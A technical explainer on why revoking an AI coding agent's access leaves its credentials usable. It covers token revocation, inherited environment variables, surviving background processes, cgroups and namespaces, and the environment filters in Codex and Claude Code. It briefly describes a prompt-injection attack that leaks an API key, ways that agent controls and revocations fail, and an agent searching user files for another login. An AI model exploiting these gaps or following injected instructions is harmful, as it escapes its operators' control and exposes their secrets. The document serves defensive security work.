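# Credentials cached in an AI agent's environment variables, files and child processes

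## What revoking an agent's access does to the credentials it already holds

An AI agent that runs commands on a computer uses passwords, keys, tokens and certificates as credentials to prove its identity to services. People usually stop an agent by revoking its access, most often by disabling the account it signs in with. This limits which credentials the agent can obtain from then on. Credentials it obtained earlier may remain in files, logs or the memory of running programs, and whether they still work depends on the type of credential and how the service checks it.

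An agent program is the software that calls the model, runs the commands the model generates and returns their output to it. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two examples. The agent's workspace is the machine, container or virtual machine where the program runs, including its files and running processes. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, once a developer starts Claude Code in a directory, it can access the project's files, the state of its Git repository (Git is the standard tool for tracking versions of code), and the terminal, where it can run any command the developer could.

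Many of those commands are of little use without a login. A test suite connects to a database, a deployment script calls a cloud provider, and uploading code means authenticating to the site that hosts it. Anthropic notes in its guide to secure deployment that agents often need credentials for this sort of work. On a developer's own laptop, nobody has to hand them over, because the commands can find them in configuration files, saved logins and environment variables, the named values that a program receives when it starts. UT Austin's *Protecting secrets*, a set of 2026 course slides, describes coding agents as acting with the user's access. They can read source trees, caches, logs and any secret that file permissions allow, and they can send what they read to any network destination they can reach. Some agent programs restrict this. By default, according to OpenAI, the local versions of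 Codex have no network access and can write only inside the active workspace. A developer can loosen both limits, and the limit on writing does not stop a command from reading a saved login.

### How a service checks a credential

Most of these credentials are bearer credentials, which a service accepts from anyone who presents them, so a copy in a forgotten log file works as well as the original.

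The simplest kind of credential is a static key, which can be a password, an API key, or a personal access token (a string that a user generates on a code-hosting site so that tools can log in without a password). A static key works until someone cancels it or it expires, which may be months away, and some never expire. The *Hardening Guide* for Kubernetes, a system for running containers across many machines, warns that an older type of service-account token stays valid until an administrator deletes the account.

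Access tokens last for minutes or hours. Amazon Web Services says its temporary credentials last one hour by default and up to 12 hours if an administrator allows it. A refresh token usually lasts much longer and is used only to obtain new access tokens. A login that seems to last for weeks is often a series of short-lived access tokens obtained with a refresh token stored on disk.

A client certificate pairs a private key with a signed statement of whose key it is. The client proves it has the key without sending it, so the certificate is not strictly a bearer credential. This distinction matters little in a workspace, because Kubernetes offers no way to password-protect the key and anyone who can read the file can use it.

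*OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) describes two main ways for a service to check a token in OAuth, the protocol through which a program gets limited access to a user's account. In one, the token is a handle, a string that refers to a record at the issuer, and the service queries the issuer each time a client presents it. If the issuer deletes the record, the next request fails. In the other, the token is self-contained. It carries the user's identity, the permissions and an expiry date, all signed by the issuer, and the service needs only the issuer's public key and a clock to check it. This saves a query on every request, but the service doesn't find out when a token has been revoked. If the service consults no stored records at all, the only option is to stop issuing new tokens and wait for the outstanding ones to expire, as *Revoking Access*, a guide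 for developers, explains.

Kubernetes has the same problem with client certificates, because administrators cannot revoke them individually. To invalidate a certificate before it expires, they have to re-key the certificate authority that signed it, which can disrupt the whole cluster.

One compromise is for the issuer to distribute a list of revoked tokens for services to consult. A more common one is to combine short-lived self-contained tokens with a refresh token that the issuer checks itself. If each access token lives for a time *L* and the issuer stops issuing new ones at time *t*, then no copy works after *t* + *L*. Access can therefore continue for up to an hour with one-hour tokens, or half a day with 12-hour tokens.

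| Credential | How the service checks it | What ends it before its expiry date | Can it obtain a new credential? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static key | Compares it with stored records | Someone cancels or changes it at the service | Only if its permissions allow it to create credentials |
| Access token (handle) | Queries the issuer at each use | The issuer deletes the record | Only if its permissions allow it to create credentials |
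| Access token (self-contained) | Verifies the signature and expiry date | Nothing, unless the service also consults a revocation list | Only if its permissions allow it to create credentials |
| Refresh token | The issuer checks it at each exchange | The issuer revokes it | Yes |
| Client certificate | Verifies the signature and expiry date | In Kubernetes, re-keying the certificate authority | Only if its permissions allow it to create credentials |

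The condition in the last column is easy to overlook. Kubernetes, for instance, has an interface that generates short-lived tokens, so a certificate holder who is allowed to call it can create more credentials, each with its own expiry date.

### Ending a session, revoking a credential, deleting a copy

People use "revoking access" to mean several actions with different effects. One is ending a session, which is a period of access that starts with a sign-in and during which the sign-in service may issue shorter-lived credentials. Ending the session stops the service from issuing more of these credentials, but may have no other effect.

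AWS's *Understanding authentication sessions in IAM Identity Center*, the documentation for the company's sign-in service, describes what happens when an administrator disables a user. The user immediately loses the ability to sign in or open anything new, and applications that rely on the sign-in drop the user at their next refresh, within about 30 minutes. In a role session, a person or tool takes on a set of permissions, called a role, and receives temporary keys for it. Those keys keep working for as long as the administrator originally configured, up to 12 hours, even if the user is disabled, signs out or is deleted. AWS designed role sessions this way so that long-running commands would not stop halfway, and an administrator has to use a separate measure to end one early.

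Microsoft makes a similar distinction. An administrator can disable an agent identity, the type of account that Microsoft's sign-in service, Entra, provides for AI agents. The identity can then no longer receive tokens or authenticate, according to Microsoft's *Disable agent identities in your tenant*, but both of these effects concern future requests. For ordinary user accounts, Microsoft lists disabling the account and revoking its refresh tokens as two separate commands. An access token can still work after both commands, because administrators cannot revoke Microsoft 365 access tokens and have to let them expire, by default after an hour, according to *Revoke Microsoft 365 Refresh Tokens* (2025), a playbook entry from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency.

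Issuer-side revocation makes the service that issued or accepts a credential refuse every copy of it, wherever the copies are stored. It is the only one of these acts that works on copies nobody has found, which is why UT Austin's slides put it first in the response to a leak. Under the OAuth standard, a revocation request has to contain the token itself and come from the client that received it. An operator who deletes files first may therefore destroy the token needed for the request, and will then need another route, such as the issuer's administration page. The server also returns the same success code whether it revoked a live token or received one that was already invalid.

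The standard by Lodderstedt and colleagues requires servers to support revoking refresh tokens but only recommends it for access tokens. A server that revokes a refresh token should also invalidate the access tokens that came from the same grant, if it can. A server that revokes an access token may leave the refresh token in force, and a program that holds the refresh token can then fetch a new access token.

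*Global Token Revocation* (Parecki, 2026), a draft standard, proposes a revocation request that identifies a user instead of a token, which would suit an operator who does not know which tokens exist. The server would have to revoke all the user's refresh tokens and require a new sign-in, but invalidating access tokens would be optional. A success response would mean only that revocation has begun.

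Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, measured what can go wrong after a service receives a revocation notice. They set up eight gateways, servers that stand between an agent and its tools and decide whether each call goes through. Two receivers each passed revocation notices on to four of the gateways. The researchers then blocked one receiver's link to its gateways and ended a real login session. The receiver acknowledged and stored the notice, so the sender had good reason to think the revocation had taken effect. Its four gateways still admitted every call that reached them, 112 out of 225, in all 30 rounds of the experiment and again in a repeat on separate machines. Once the researchers restored the link, the gateways stopped all the calls. The fraction admitted, about half, reflects how the researchers divided the calls among the gateways, so it doesn't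 show how often such faults happen in practice. The experiment does show that a service can receive and store a revocation without enforcing it. In a further test, the agent chose each next call itself. With the fault in place, it made 344 calls after the revocation, which produced 145 changes to files or databases. Under normal delivery, the gateways refused all 31 calls it tried.

Deleting a copy of a credential does not affect whether a service will accept it. Other copies may survive in version history, backups or container images, and they work as well as the deleted one did. For a self-contained token or a Kubernetes client certificate, deletion may still be the only practical measure before the credential expires, and how well it protects depends on how completely the copies are found.

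A residual copy is a copy of a credential that remains after the agent's session has ended. How much it matters depends on whether it still exists, whether a service still accepts it, and whether it can be used to obtain a new credential. Deletion affects the first, and revocation or expiry affects the second. The third needs a separate check because a storage service or a database would reject a refresh token, which might make it look harmless in a quick test, but the issuer will exchange it for a token that those services accept. An access token with ten minutes left is a small problem unless a valid refresh token is stored in a nearby file.

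### Carriers of authority

Other things besides credentials can outlast an agent's session. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, use "carrier" to mean any stored or running object that can preserve, transmit or exercise authority. Their list includes delegated credentials, sessions, child processes, queued messages, timers, scheduled jobs, reservations and operations under way at an outside provider. A child process, which is a program started by another program, is a carrier in its own right because it can keep acting. By default, it also receives a copy of its parent's environment variables, including any credentials in them.

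Zhu and Wang tabulate what an operator learns from each of the usual signs that an agent has stopped. A process exit shows only that the process has ended, and authority may already have passed into credentials, remote tasks, scheduled triggers or queues. Revoking a token means that the issuer no longer accepts it, subject to the issuer's revocation rules. Credentials derived from the token, permissions cached by a service, work a service has already accepted, and anything that never depended on the token may remain in effect.

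In their example, an agent places a message in a durable queue and makes a reservation with a provider. The operator then receives confirmation that the task is cancelled, revokes the agent's token and sees the local process exit. The task appears to have stopped, but a remote worker can still pick up the queued message and turn the reservation into a completed transaction. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey of the field, similarly describes how delayed operations may outlive the approvals behind them and how a delegated agent can continue after its parent has changed plans.

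Zhu and Wang's remedy is to account for every carrier and return a verdict of "indeterminate" where evidence is missing. An operator therefore has to trace each credential in a workspace separately, including those that the agent's commands created or passed on.

### An agent disabled at 14:00

Suppose an agent starts work at 09:00 on a developer's machine. It has a 12-hour AWS role session, whose temporary keys expire at 21:00, and a Git personal access token with 90 days left. The machine's kubeconfig, the file where the Kubernetes command-line tool keeps cluster addresses and logins, holds a client certificate valid for a year. During the morning the agent starts a development server, which runs an unfinished web application for testing. The server keeps running in the background with a database password it inherited through its environment variables.

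Suppose an operator disables the agent's sign-in and does nothing else. Which of the four credentials still work a minute later, how long will they keep working, and can any of them be used to obtain another?

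## How child processes inherit environment variables and keep them

Of the four credentials in the example, the development server's database password is the least connected to the agent's account. The server never signs in as the agent. It received the password when it started and keeps a copy in memory until it exits, even if the agent's sign-in ends or someone changes or deletes the file the password came from.

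### How a new program gets its environment

Suppose the password is first set in a shell, the program that reads and runs typed commands. The command `export DB_PASSWORD=old-secret` adds that name and value to the shell's environment. Every process (a running program) has its own environment, a list of strings held in its memory. When someone starts the server from the shell, the shell makes two requests to the operating system.

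The first request, fork, duplicates the shell. The original is the parent and the duplicate is its child. According to the Linux manual page *fork(2)*, the two start with the same memory contents but run in separate memory spaces, so nothing one writes to memory afterwards affects the other. The child's memory includes a copy of the environment.

The second request, execve, replaces the program running in the child with the server. The shell's code and data disappear from the child, but execve also takes a list of strings that becomes the new program's environment, according to Ubuntu's manual page for execve. A shell passes on everything it has exported. Some agent programs filter the list at this step. Once the server is running, its copy of the password is independent of the shell's, and the shell has no ordinary way to update or remove it.

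A short terminal session demonstrates this:

```
$ export DB_PASSWORD=old-secret
$ sleep 600 &
[1] 4127
$ unset DB_PASSWORD
$ echo "In the shell: $DB_PASSWORD"
In the shell:
$ tr '\0' '\n' < /proc/4127/environ | grep DB_PASSWORD
DB_PASSWORD=old-secret
```

The second command starts `sleep`, which only waits ten minutes, in the background as process 4127. `unset` then removes the password from the shell. The last command prints the environment that process 4127 started with, and the password is still there. `sleep` doesn't need a database password, but the shell passes every exported variable to every program it starts.

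A developer can also set the variable and run the command on one line, as in `DB_PASSWORD=old-secret npm run dev`. According to *environ(7)* in the Linux man-pages, this defines the variable only for the process that runs the command. The password never enters the shell's own environment, so someone who checks there for leftover secrets won't find it, even while the server has a working copy.

Many projects keep environment variables in a file called `.env`. A server, or a library it uses, reads the file at startup and copies the values into the server's environment, so editing or deleting the file doesn't affect a server that is already running. Even a restart may not pick up a new value, because the common libraries for reading `.env` files don't overwrite variables the process has inherited.

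Agent programs follow the same rules. According to Anthropic, Claude Code runs each shell command in a separate process, so a variable that one command exports is not available to the next. Cloudflare's documentation page *Environment variables* describes the same behaviour in the company's code sandboxes. A token that the agent exports in one command therefore disappears when the command ends, unless the command left another program running. Variables that Claude Code received at launch spread much further. Besides shell commands, Claude Code starts several other kinds of process, according to Anthropic, including hooks (commands that run automatically at set points) and local MCP servers (programs that give the agent extra tools). Some of these run for as long as Claude Code does.

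### Reading the environment of a running process

Linux presents each process's starting environment as a file, `/proc/PID/environ`, where PID is the process's number. Permission to read it depends on a ptrace access check, according to Linux man-pages' *proc_pid_environ(5)* (2026). Linux uses these checks to decide whether one process may inspect or debug another. Roughly, the process reading the file must run as the same user as the target or have an administrator's power to inspect any process. An agent that runs under a developer's account can therefore usually read the environments of the developer's other programs, including those that started before the agent did. A container or sandbox can prevent this by hiding those processes.

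The file can be out of date because it records the environment only as it stood at execve. Jane Street's *Inspecting the environment of a running process*, a post on the trading firm's technical blog, demonstrates this with a small program that adds its input to its own environment. The file still lists only the one variable the program started with.

In the terminal example, the `export` came after the shell had started, so the shell's own `/proc/PID/environ` never showed the password, before or after `unset`. Similarly, a server that loads a `.env` file itself has the password, but a search of every `/proc/PID/environ` on the machine won't find it.

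Some programs delete a secret from their environment after reading it, as a precaution, but the original string usually stays in memory and still appears in `/proc/<pid>/environ`. Finding a password in that file is good evidence that the process received it. Not finding one is weak evidence that it didn't, because a process can make the file refer to a different part of its memory.

### Credentials that a program read from a file

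Many programs read a credential file once, at startup, and keep the contents in memory without using an environment variable. If an operator deletes the file, the program keeps using the copy in memory, which doesn't appear in `/proc/PID/environ`.

Deleting a credential file may not remove its contents. Linux keeps them on disk as long as any process has the file open, and fork gives a child copies of its parent's open file descriptors. The child can therefore keep reading a file that its parent had open at the fork, even after the file is deleted.

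Claude Code's settings file can contain environment variables. A running copy of Claude Code applies new or changed values when a developer saves them, but it does not unset a variable removed from the file until the next launch, according to Anthropic's *Environment variables*. If a developer deletes an API key from the file at 14:00 and does not restart Claude Code, commands the agent starts at 14:05 can still inherit the key, even though the developer may reasonably believe the agent no longer has it.

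Overwriting the key should work better than deleting it. When a developer can't unset a variable, Anthropic suggests setting it to an empty string, but only subprocesses started afterwards inherit the empty value. A development server that is already running keeps the old value, and a feature that reads its variables once at startup keeps it until Claude Code restarts. Variables that come from the shell are fixed when Claude Code launches, so changing them in the shell doesn't affect a running copy.

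### Processes that outlive the agent

Linux does not end a child process when its parent exits. A process can have the kernel, the core of the operating system, send it a signal when its parent ends, but according to Linux man-pages, fork resets this setting in any child the process creates. Many leftover programs end when their terminal closes, because that causes a "hangup" signal that stops most of them. Programs can avoid that signal in several common ways.

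| How the program starts | Why it keeps running | Where its credentials come from |
|---|---|---|
| `command &` | Bash, a common shell, normally leaves background jobs running on an ordinary exit, though closing the terminal window often ends them | A copy of the shell's environment |
| `nohup command &` | It ignores the hangup signal | A copy of the shell's environment |
| `setsid command` | It has no terminal, so a closing terminal does not affect it | A copy of the shell's environment |
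| In a terminal multiplexer, such as tmux | A separate server process keeps the shells running after the window closes | Mostly the environment in which the tmux server first started |
| By a file watcher | The watcher starts a new build or test at each change to a file, until someone stops it | A copy of the watcher's environment, made anew each time |
| From a cron entry | The cron service starts a new process at each scheduled time | The cron entry itself, and any files the job reads |

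The programs in the last three rows can pass an old credential to new processes. If a developer first starts tmux from a shell that has the database password, a window opened in it two weeks later may well have the password too. A file watcher that started before the password changed keeps passing the old one to every test run. Killing a process that cron started does little, because cron will start another on schedule until someone deletes the entry.

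Development servers mostly survive because they are meant to run until someone stops them. An agent can deliberately start one in the background. If a command in Claude Code reaches its time limit (two minutes by default), Claude Code also normally moves it to the background without being asked and leaves it running.

Claude Code stops its background commands when it exits. On macOS and Linux, this includes processes that detached themselves with `setsid`, according to Anthropic's *Interactive mode*. Docker's agent program also ends all background jobs when the agent's session ends, and stopping a single job ends its child processes, according to Docker's *Background Jobs Tool*.

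A developer can also send a Claude Code conversation to the background instead of exiting. Running shell commands carry over, as do scheduled tasks created with the `/loop` command, according to Anthropic's *Agent view*. A separate service called the supervisor runs the conversation, so the developer can close the terminal. If the conversation has finished or is waiting for a message, and nobody has it open, the supervisor stops its process after about an hour. Background commands that the main conversation started keep running and pass to the conversation's next process, if there is one. A development server can therefore keep running after the agent's process has ended. Deleting the conversation or shutting down the machine stops the server. Setting the variable `CLAUDE_CODE_DISABLE_BG_EXIT_HANDOFF` to 1 makes background commands end with the process.

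Time limits help when Claude Code runs unattended, such as in the cloud. In that case a background command usually gets 30 minutes by default, and the agent can ask for up to two hours. Anthropic applies no limit to background commands in a local conversation on a developer's machine. An unattended Claude Code process reports that it is running while a background agent is at work, but a development server does not count towards this status, so the process can report "idle" while the server is still running.

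SIGKILL, the strongest kill signal, ends a process immediately, before it can run any cleanup code. If an operator sends it only to the agent program, the background commands may keep running.

### Killing every process the agent started

A development server is often several processes. `npm run dev` starts a shell, which starts the server, which may start workers. The obvious way to stop them all is to list every descendant of the agent program's process ID and kill each one.

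This works only while the chain of recorded parents still links each process to the agent. When a parent exits, Linux gives its children a new parent. This is normally init, the first process on the machine or in the container, unless a nearer ancestor has registered to adopt orphans, according to Linux man-pages' *pid_namespaces(7)*. If the agent runs a short script that starts the server and exits, the server's recorded parent becomes init, and nothing in the process tree connects it to the agent. The list can also go out of date while the operator works through it, because a process may start another one just before it dies.

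For Claude Code there is a partial remedy. It sets the variable `CLAUDECODE` to 1 in the processes it starts, and their descendants inherit the variable along with everything else. On Linux, this command lists the processes that have it:

```
$ grep -lz '^CLAUDECODE=1$' /proc/[0-9]*/environ 2>/dev/null
```

The search finds orphaned processes, because a process keeps its environment when its parent changes. It misses programs that started with a cleared environment. It can also match processes the developer started, because Claude Code's editor extensions set the same variable in the editor's terminals.

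The control group, or cgroup, is one of two Linux kernel features that make it possible to kill every process an agent has created, as long as someone sets them up before the agent runs. *Control Group v2* (Heo, 2015) describes cgroups as a mechanism for organising processes hierarchically. A new process begins in its parent's cgroup and stays there even if its parent dies or it detaches from the terminal. Brauner (2021) documented a file named `cgroup.kill`, and if an operator writes "1" to it, the kernel sends SIGKILL to every process in that cgroup and all the cgroups below it. This includes processes being started at that moment, which a list of processes made earlier would miss.

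The file doesn't exist in the root cgroup, so the agent needs its own cgroup. On most Linux distributions, putting `systemd-run --user --scope` before the agent program's name creates one. A process with sufficient permissions can still move itself to another cgroup before the kill, so this method works better against leftover processes than against a program that is trying to escape.

The other feature, the PID namespace, is harder to leave. It gives a group of processes its own numbering, starting from 1, and each container normally has its own namespace. Process 1 is the namespace's init. If it ends, the kernel kills every other process in the namespace with SIGKILL, and no new process can start there. A process stays in the namespace it was created in, so it cannot escape to one above it. Init should be killed from a parent namespace, where SIGKILL always works, because processes inside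 the namespace can't force their own init to stop.

If the agent program is process 1 in its container, everything in the container ends when the agent does. Many development containers instead run a placeholder as process 1, such as a shell or an endless `sleep`, and start the agent later. Ending the agent in such a container leaves the development server running, so the operator has to stop the container to end the server.

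Neither method reaches processes that another service starts at the agent's request. If the agent runs `docker run`, the Docker service creates the container outside the agent's cgroup and PID namespace. If the agent opens a window in a tmux server that was already running, the window belongs to that server's cgroup. Even killing every process may leave traces of the password in freed memory or swap space on disk.

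### The development server at 14:01

A minute after the operator disables the agent's sign-in, the development server is still running and the database still accepts the server's password. The password is a static key, so it will work until someone changes it or it expires. The server will run until someone stops it or the machine shuts down, and in the meantime anyone who can open the unfinished application in a browser may be able to make it query the database.

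Someone with the password can use it to create another credential only if the database account has permission to create users. Development accounts often do, because it is convenient. If this one does, the agent or anyone else with the password could have added a second login during the morning, and changing the first password would not affect it. The operator should check the database's list of users.

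Killing the whole process tree stops the server from using its copy of the password, but any copy in a `.env` file or a process outside the tree still works. Changing the password at the database, which is issuer-side revocation, makes every copy useless for new connections but may not close existing ones. PostgreSQL, for example, checks the password when a connection opens and doesn't close the connection if the password changes later. A server that keeps a few connections open, as web applications commonly do, could therefore continue reading and writing data after the change.

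The safest course is to change the password first and then kill the server. If the operator kills the server first, a watcher or supervisor may restart it, and it will log in again with the old password. After the change, a restarted server can't connect until someone gives it the new password. If the developer puts the new password in the same `.env` file, the workspace will again contain a working copy.

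## How agent programs filter the environment of the commands they run

The development server in the example got the database password because the shell passed on every variable it had. If an agent program removes a secret before it starts a command, neither the command nor any program it starts receives a copy. Codex and Claude Code can both do this, but a developer normally has to turn it on.

The agent program takes the parent process's environment variables, applies its filter rules in order, and uses whatever is left as the new process's environment.

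### Codex's shell environment policy

Codex reads its settings from a file called `config.toml`. One group of settings there, `shell_environment_policy`, controls which variables Codex passes to the subprocesses it launches, according to OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration*. The steps run in this order in *exec env.rs*, a source file from a third-party fork of Codex:

1. `inherit` chooses the starting set. With `all`, the command starts with every variable Codex has. With `core`, it starts with a few basics such as `PATH`, `HOME` and `USER`, and with `none` it starts with nothing.
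2. An automatic filter removes every variable whose name contains KEY, SECRET or TOKEN, in capitals or lower case. Setting `ignore_default_excludes` to `true` skips this step.
3. `exclude` removes variables whose names match patterns the developer has listed, such as `AWS_*`.
4. `set` adds variables with values that the developer has written into the file, and overwrites any inherited variable of the same name.
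5. `include_only`, if the developer has filled it in, removes every variable whose name is not on its list.

Only step 4 can add variables, so if the automatic filter has removed `GITHUB_TOKEN`, listing it under `include_only` does not bring it back. A developer could restore it with `set`, but that means writing the token's value into `config.toml`, which creates another copy of the credential on disk. It is better to switch off the automatic filter and list the few variables that commands need, including `GITHUB_TOKEN`, under `include_only`.

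The order also matters for an example in OpenAI's guide, which starts from `none`, uses `set` to add `PATH` and `MY_FLAG`, and then uses `include_only` to allow only `PATH` and `HOME`. If Codex applies the steps in the order above, the command receives only `PATH`, because step 5 removes `MY_FLAG` and `HOME` was never added.

Local MCP servers have their own environment settings. According to OpenAI's *Configuration Reference*, a developer can use `env_vars` to name extra variables to forward to a server, or `env` to set values directly. A secret set under `env` is stored in the configuration file.

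### Codex's defaults as of September 2026

Guides to Codex disagree about what it filters when the developer has set no policy, partly because OpenAI has changed the defaults. In May 2025 the policy started from `core` and the automatic filter was on, according to *feat: introduce support for shell_environment_policy*, the code change that introduced the policy. A year later OpenAI's *Sample Configuration* gave `all` as the starting set, with the filter still on. Vaughan (2026) listed the same defaults in April, in *Codex CLI Shell Environment Policy*, and still described the filter as automatic in July, in *The Shell Snapshot Blind Spot*.

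The most recent official version is OpenAI's *示例配置*, the Chinese edition of the sample configuration, as it stood on 3 September 2026. The starting set there is still `all`, but `ignore_default_excludes` now defaults to `true`. If a developer has set no policy, every command Codex runs therefore inherits all of Codex's variables. OpenAI doesn't say there when the program changed, so the older documentation may already have been wrong when Vaughan relied on it.

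In the older sample file, values from `set` always take precedence, but in the newer one the list of included names can still remove them, which matches the order in the forked code. OpenAI has also added a `filters` table, in which the developer marks each pattern `include` or `exclude`, and advises against combining it with the older lists in the same configuration file.

The new sample sets `ignore_default_excludes = false`, but the default is `true`, which leaves the filter off. Users who copy that part of the sample turn the filter on, perhaps without noticing. Setting the value explicitly avoids depending on the default.

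### Eight variables through the filter

Suppose a developer starts Codex from a shell with the eight variables below. The third column shows what a command receives under the September 2026 defaults, and the fourth shows the result with the automatic filter on. The fifth adds the 13 exclusion patterns that Vaughan recommends, including `AWS_*`, `*PASSWORD*`, `*CREDENTIAL*` and `DATABASE_URL`. The last column starts from `core` instead of `all`.

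| Variable | What it contains | Defaults | Automatic filter on | Filter and Vaughan's exclusions | `inherit = "core"` |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `PATH` | Directories to search for programs | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| `HOME` | The user's home directory | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| `LD_LIBRARY_PATH` | Directories to search for shared libraries | Kept | Kept | Kept | Removed |
| `TOKENIZERS_PARALLELISM` | A setting for a text-processing library | Kept | Removed | Removed | Removed |
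| `GITHUB_TOKEN` | A GitHub access token | Kept | Removed | Removed | Removed |
| `GITHUB_PAT` | A GitHub personal access token | Kept | Kept | Kept | Removed |
| `PGPASSWORD` | A PostgreSQL password | Kept | Kept | Removed | Removed |
| `DATABASE_URL` | A database address, often with the user name and password in it | Kept | Kept | Removed | Removed |

The automatic filter catches one of the four credentials. It misses `PGPASSWORD` and `DATABASE_URL` because neither name contains any of the filter's three words, and it would miss the `DB_PASSWORD` variable from the development server for the same reason. It also removes `TOKENIZERS_PARALLELISM`, which isn't a credential but has "TOKEN" in its name.

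Vaughan's exclusions match both database variables but not `GITHUB_PAT`. This gap is harmless in Vaughan's own configuration, which also sets `inherit` to `core` and so removes `GITHUB_PAT` before the exclusions apply. That setting also removes every variable the exclusions target, so they have almost no effect unless someone later changes `core` back to `all`, perhaps to fix a broken build.

A developer can try a stricter policy for a single run without editing the file. This command, from OpenAI's guide, removes everything except two variables:

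```
$ codex --config 'shell_environment_policy.include_only=["PATH","HOME"]'
```

The developer can check any filtering policy by having the agent run `bash -c 'compgen -e'`, which prints the names of the exported variables but not their values. The more obvious command, `env`, also prints the values, which the agent program would send to the model and might save in its record of the conversation.

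### Claude Code's subprocess scrubbing

Setting the variable `CLAUDE_CODE_SUBPROCESS_ENV_SCRUB` to 1 makes Claude Code strip credentials from the environments of shell commands, hooks and local MCP servers, according to Anthropic. It removes Anthropic and cloud provider credentials, along with any other variable it recognises as a credential. It also removes credentials embedded in the addresses of package registries, the sites that tools such as npm and pip download code from. Codex's automatic filter could miss those, because a variable such as `PIP_INDEX_URL` can contain a password without having any of the three words the filter looks for in its name.

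In its description of the switch, Anthropic doesn't specify which other variables Claude Code recognises. A developer with an unusual variable, such as one holding a password for an in-house service, should use `compgen` to check whether it has been removed.

Claude Code itself keeps the credentials, because it needs them to call the model. The switch protects them mainly against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads, such as a web page or a bug report. The instructions might tell the agent to run a command that sends `$ANTHROPIC_API_KEY` to the attacker's server. The shell replaces the variable's name with its value before running the command, so the key can leak even if it never appears in the conversation. With scrubbing on, the variable isn't set in the shell, so the command sends an empty string.

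On Linux, a command could still read the key from Claude Code's `/proc/PID/environ`, so the switch also runs shell commands in a separate PID namespace, where they can't see the machine's other processes. The *Environment variable policy* of ixt, a tool that installs and runs other command-line tools, similarly offers two levels of protection, depending on whether the Linux sandboxing program bubblewrap is installed. Without process isolation, a tool with a filtered environment can still read its parent process's environment.

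Anthropic describes the namespace only for shell commands. Hooks and MCP servers don't receive the variables either, but a hook or server running as the same user as Claude Code may still be able to read Claude Code's environment. A hook the developer wrote poses less risk than an MCP server downloaded from a stranger.

The isolation stops `ps`, `pgrep` and `kill` from working on processes outside the namespace, so the agent can't stop a development server that the developer started in another terminal. An operator looking for leftover processes should search from an ordinary terminal, because a search from the agent's shell would miss any outside the namespace.

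Scrubbing is off unless someone sets the variable, with one documented exception. `claude-code-action`, Anthropic's GitHub integration, turns it on when the repository's owner has configured `allowed_non_write_users`, which lets people without write access trigger the agent. Strangers can then write text that the agent reads, which makes prompt injection much more likely than on a developer's own laptop.

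### Denylists and allowlists

Codex's automatic filter and Claude Code's scrubbing are denylists, which pass on everything except what a rule identifies as secret. An allowlist, such as `include_only` or `core`, passes on only what someone has named. The difference matters most for variables that nobody considered when writing the rules. If a developer later adds `SLACK_WEBHOOK_URL`, a denylist based on Codex's three words will pass it on, even though anyone who has the URL can post messages with it.

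Denylists can fail even when a developer has considered them carefully. The developers of an AI extension for TYPO3, a system for managing websites, documented a tool that let a model read environment variables and chose which values to hide by variable name alone. It sent the full value of a variable called `GITHUB_PAT` to the model provider. One remedy is to check the values as well, because many services give their tokens a recognisable format. GitHub's personal access tokens often begin with `ghp_`. The TYPO3 developers tested two such checks on 12 formats of secret, and one masked 11 while the other masked four. Checking values helps with `DATABASE_URL`, where a password sits in a predictable place in an address, but not with `PGPASSWORD=old-secret`, because an ordinary password can look like any other string.

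An allowlist doesn't have to recognise secrets, but someone has to work out which variables each program needs. Bernstein, a program that launches other coding agents, allows a short list of basic variables plus a few for each agent, according to Bernstein's *env isolation*. For example, Claude Code receives `ANTHROPIC_API_KEY`, and Codex receives three variables for OpenAI's service. Bernstein drops everything else before the agent starts, so the database password in `DATABASE_URL` reaches neither the agent program nor its commands. The agent program still has the model provider's key, and may pass it to the commands unless it has a filter of its own.

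Assay's *Environment Filtering Reference* describes a sandbox that offers both approaches. By default it removes variables whose names match patterns, including TOKEN, SECRET, KEY and PASSWORD. The PASSWORD pattern would have caught `PGPASSWORD`. A strict mode passes on only a small set of variables plus any the developer allows, and a passthrough mode filters nothing. Assay's developers recommend passthrough only for debugging and for trusted code in a controlled environment, and never for production.

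An allowlist is better for an agent that reads untrusted material, because omitting a needed variable usually causes an error that someone can fix, while a secret missing from a denylist can go unnoticed until someone uses it. A denylist is more convenient on a developer's own machine, where projects need many different variables and the agent can often read the same secrets from files anyway.

### Commands that fail or slow down

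Filtering also removes variables that commands need. Vaughan describes a user's report on Codex's GitHub page that tools depending on `GITHUB_TOKEN` or `SENTRY_API_TOKEN` (for Sentry, a service that collects error reports) stopped working because the automatic filter had removed the tokens. The tools reported only that authentication had failed, with no sign that Codex was responsible. A developer could easily spend an hour replacing a valid token, and an agent that sees the same message may look for another login in the user's files.

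The quickest fix is to turn filtering off, but this also restores every other secret to the environment. Allowing just the token that the task needs takes slightly longer. If the developer creates a short-lived token with few permissions for the task, a leaked copy is much less useful to an attacker.

Removing an environment variable can slow a program down without causing an error. Many Linux programs use `LD_LIBRARY_PATH` to find shared libraries. If the variable is missing, a program may load a slower version of a library, or run on the CPU instead of a graphics processor, and still produce correct results. An earlier version of Codex removed library-path variables from the commands it ran, and some programs became much slower with no message to explain why. The `core` setting could cause the same slowdown today, because it doesn't keep `LD_LIBRARY_PATH`. A developer who switches to `core`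 or an allowlist should therefore compare running times before and after, as well as check that the tests pass.

### Processes and files that a filter does not reach

An agent program filters a command's environment once, when it launches the command. In the running example, tightening the policy at 14:01 would not remove the password from the development server, which already has it. The agent program also filters only the processes it starts, so the filter does not apply to a window that the agent opens in an existing tmux server.

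A variable can also return after the filter has run. Codex normally allows commands to run in a login shell, which executes the user's profile files at startup. If one of those files contains `export PGPASSWORD=old-secret`, the shell sets the password again after Codex removes it. Setting `allow_login_shell` to `false` prevents this, and OpenAI lists it as an optional way to harden Codex.

A trusted repository could override the developer's chosen policy and loosen the filter for everyone who works in it. Codex also reads a `config.toml` inside any project the developer has marked as trusted, and the file closest to the working directory takes precedence. OpenAI lists several settings that Codex ignores in project files, mostly ones that could redirect credentials to another server, but `shell_environment_policy` is not on the list.

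In Codex's cloud version, developers can configure secrets for a setup phase, which installs whatever the project needs, and Codex removes them before the agent starts work, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. This protects the secrets only if the setup script leaves no copies behind. Many setup scripts write a registry token into a package manager's configuration file, which the agent may be able to read.

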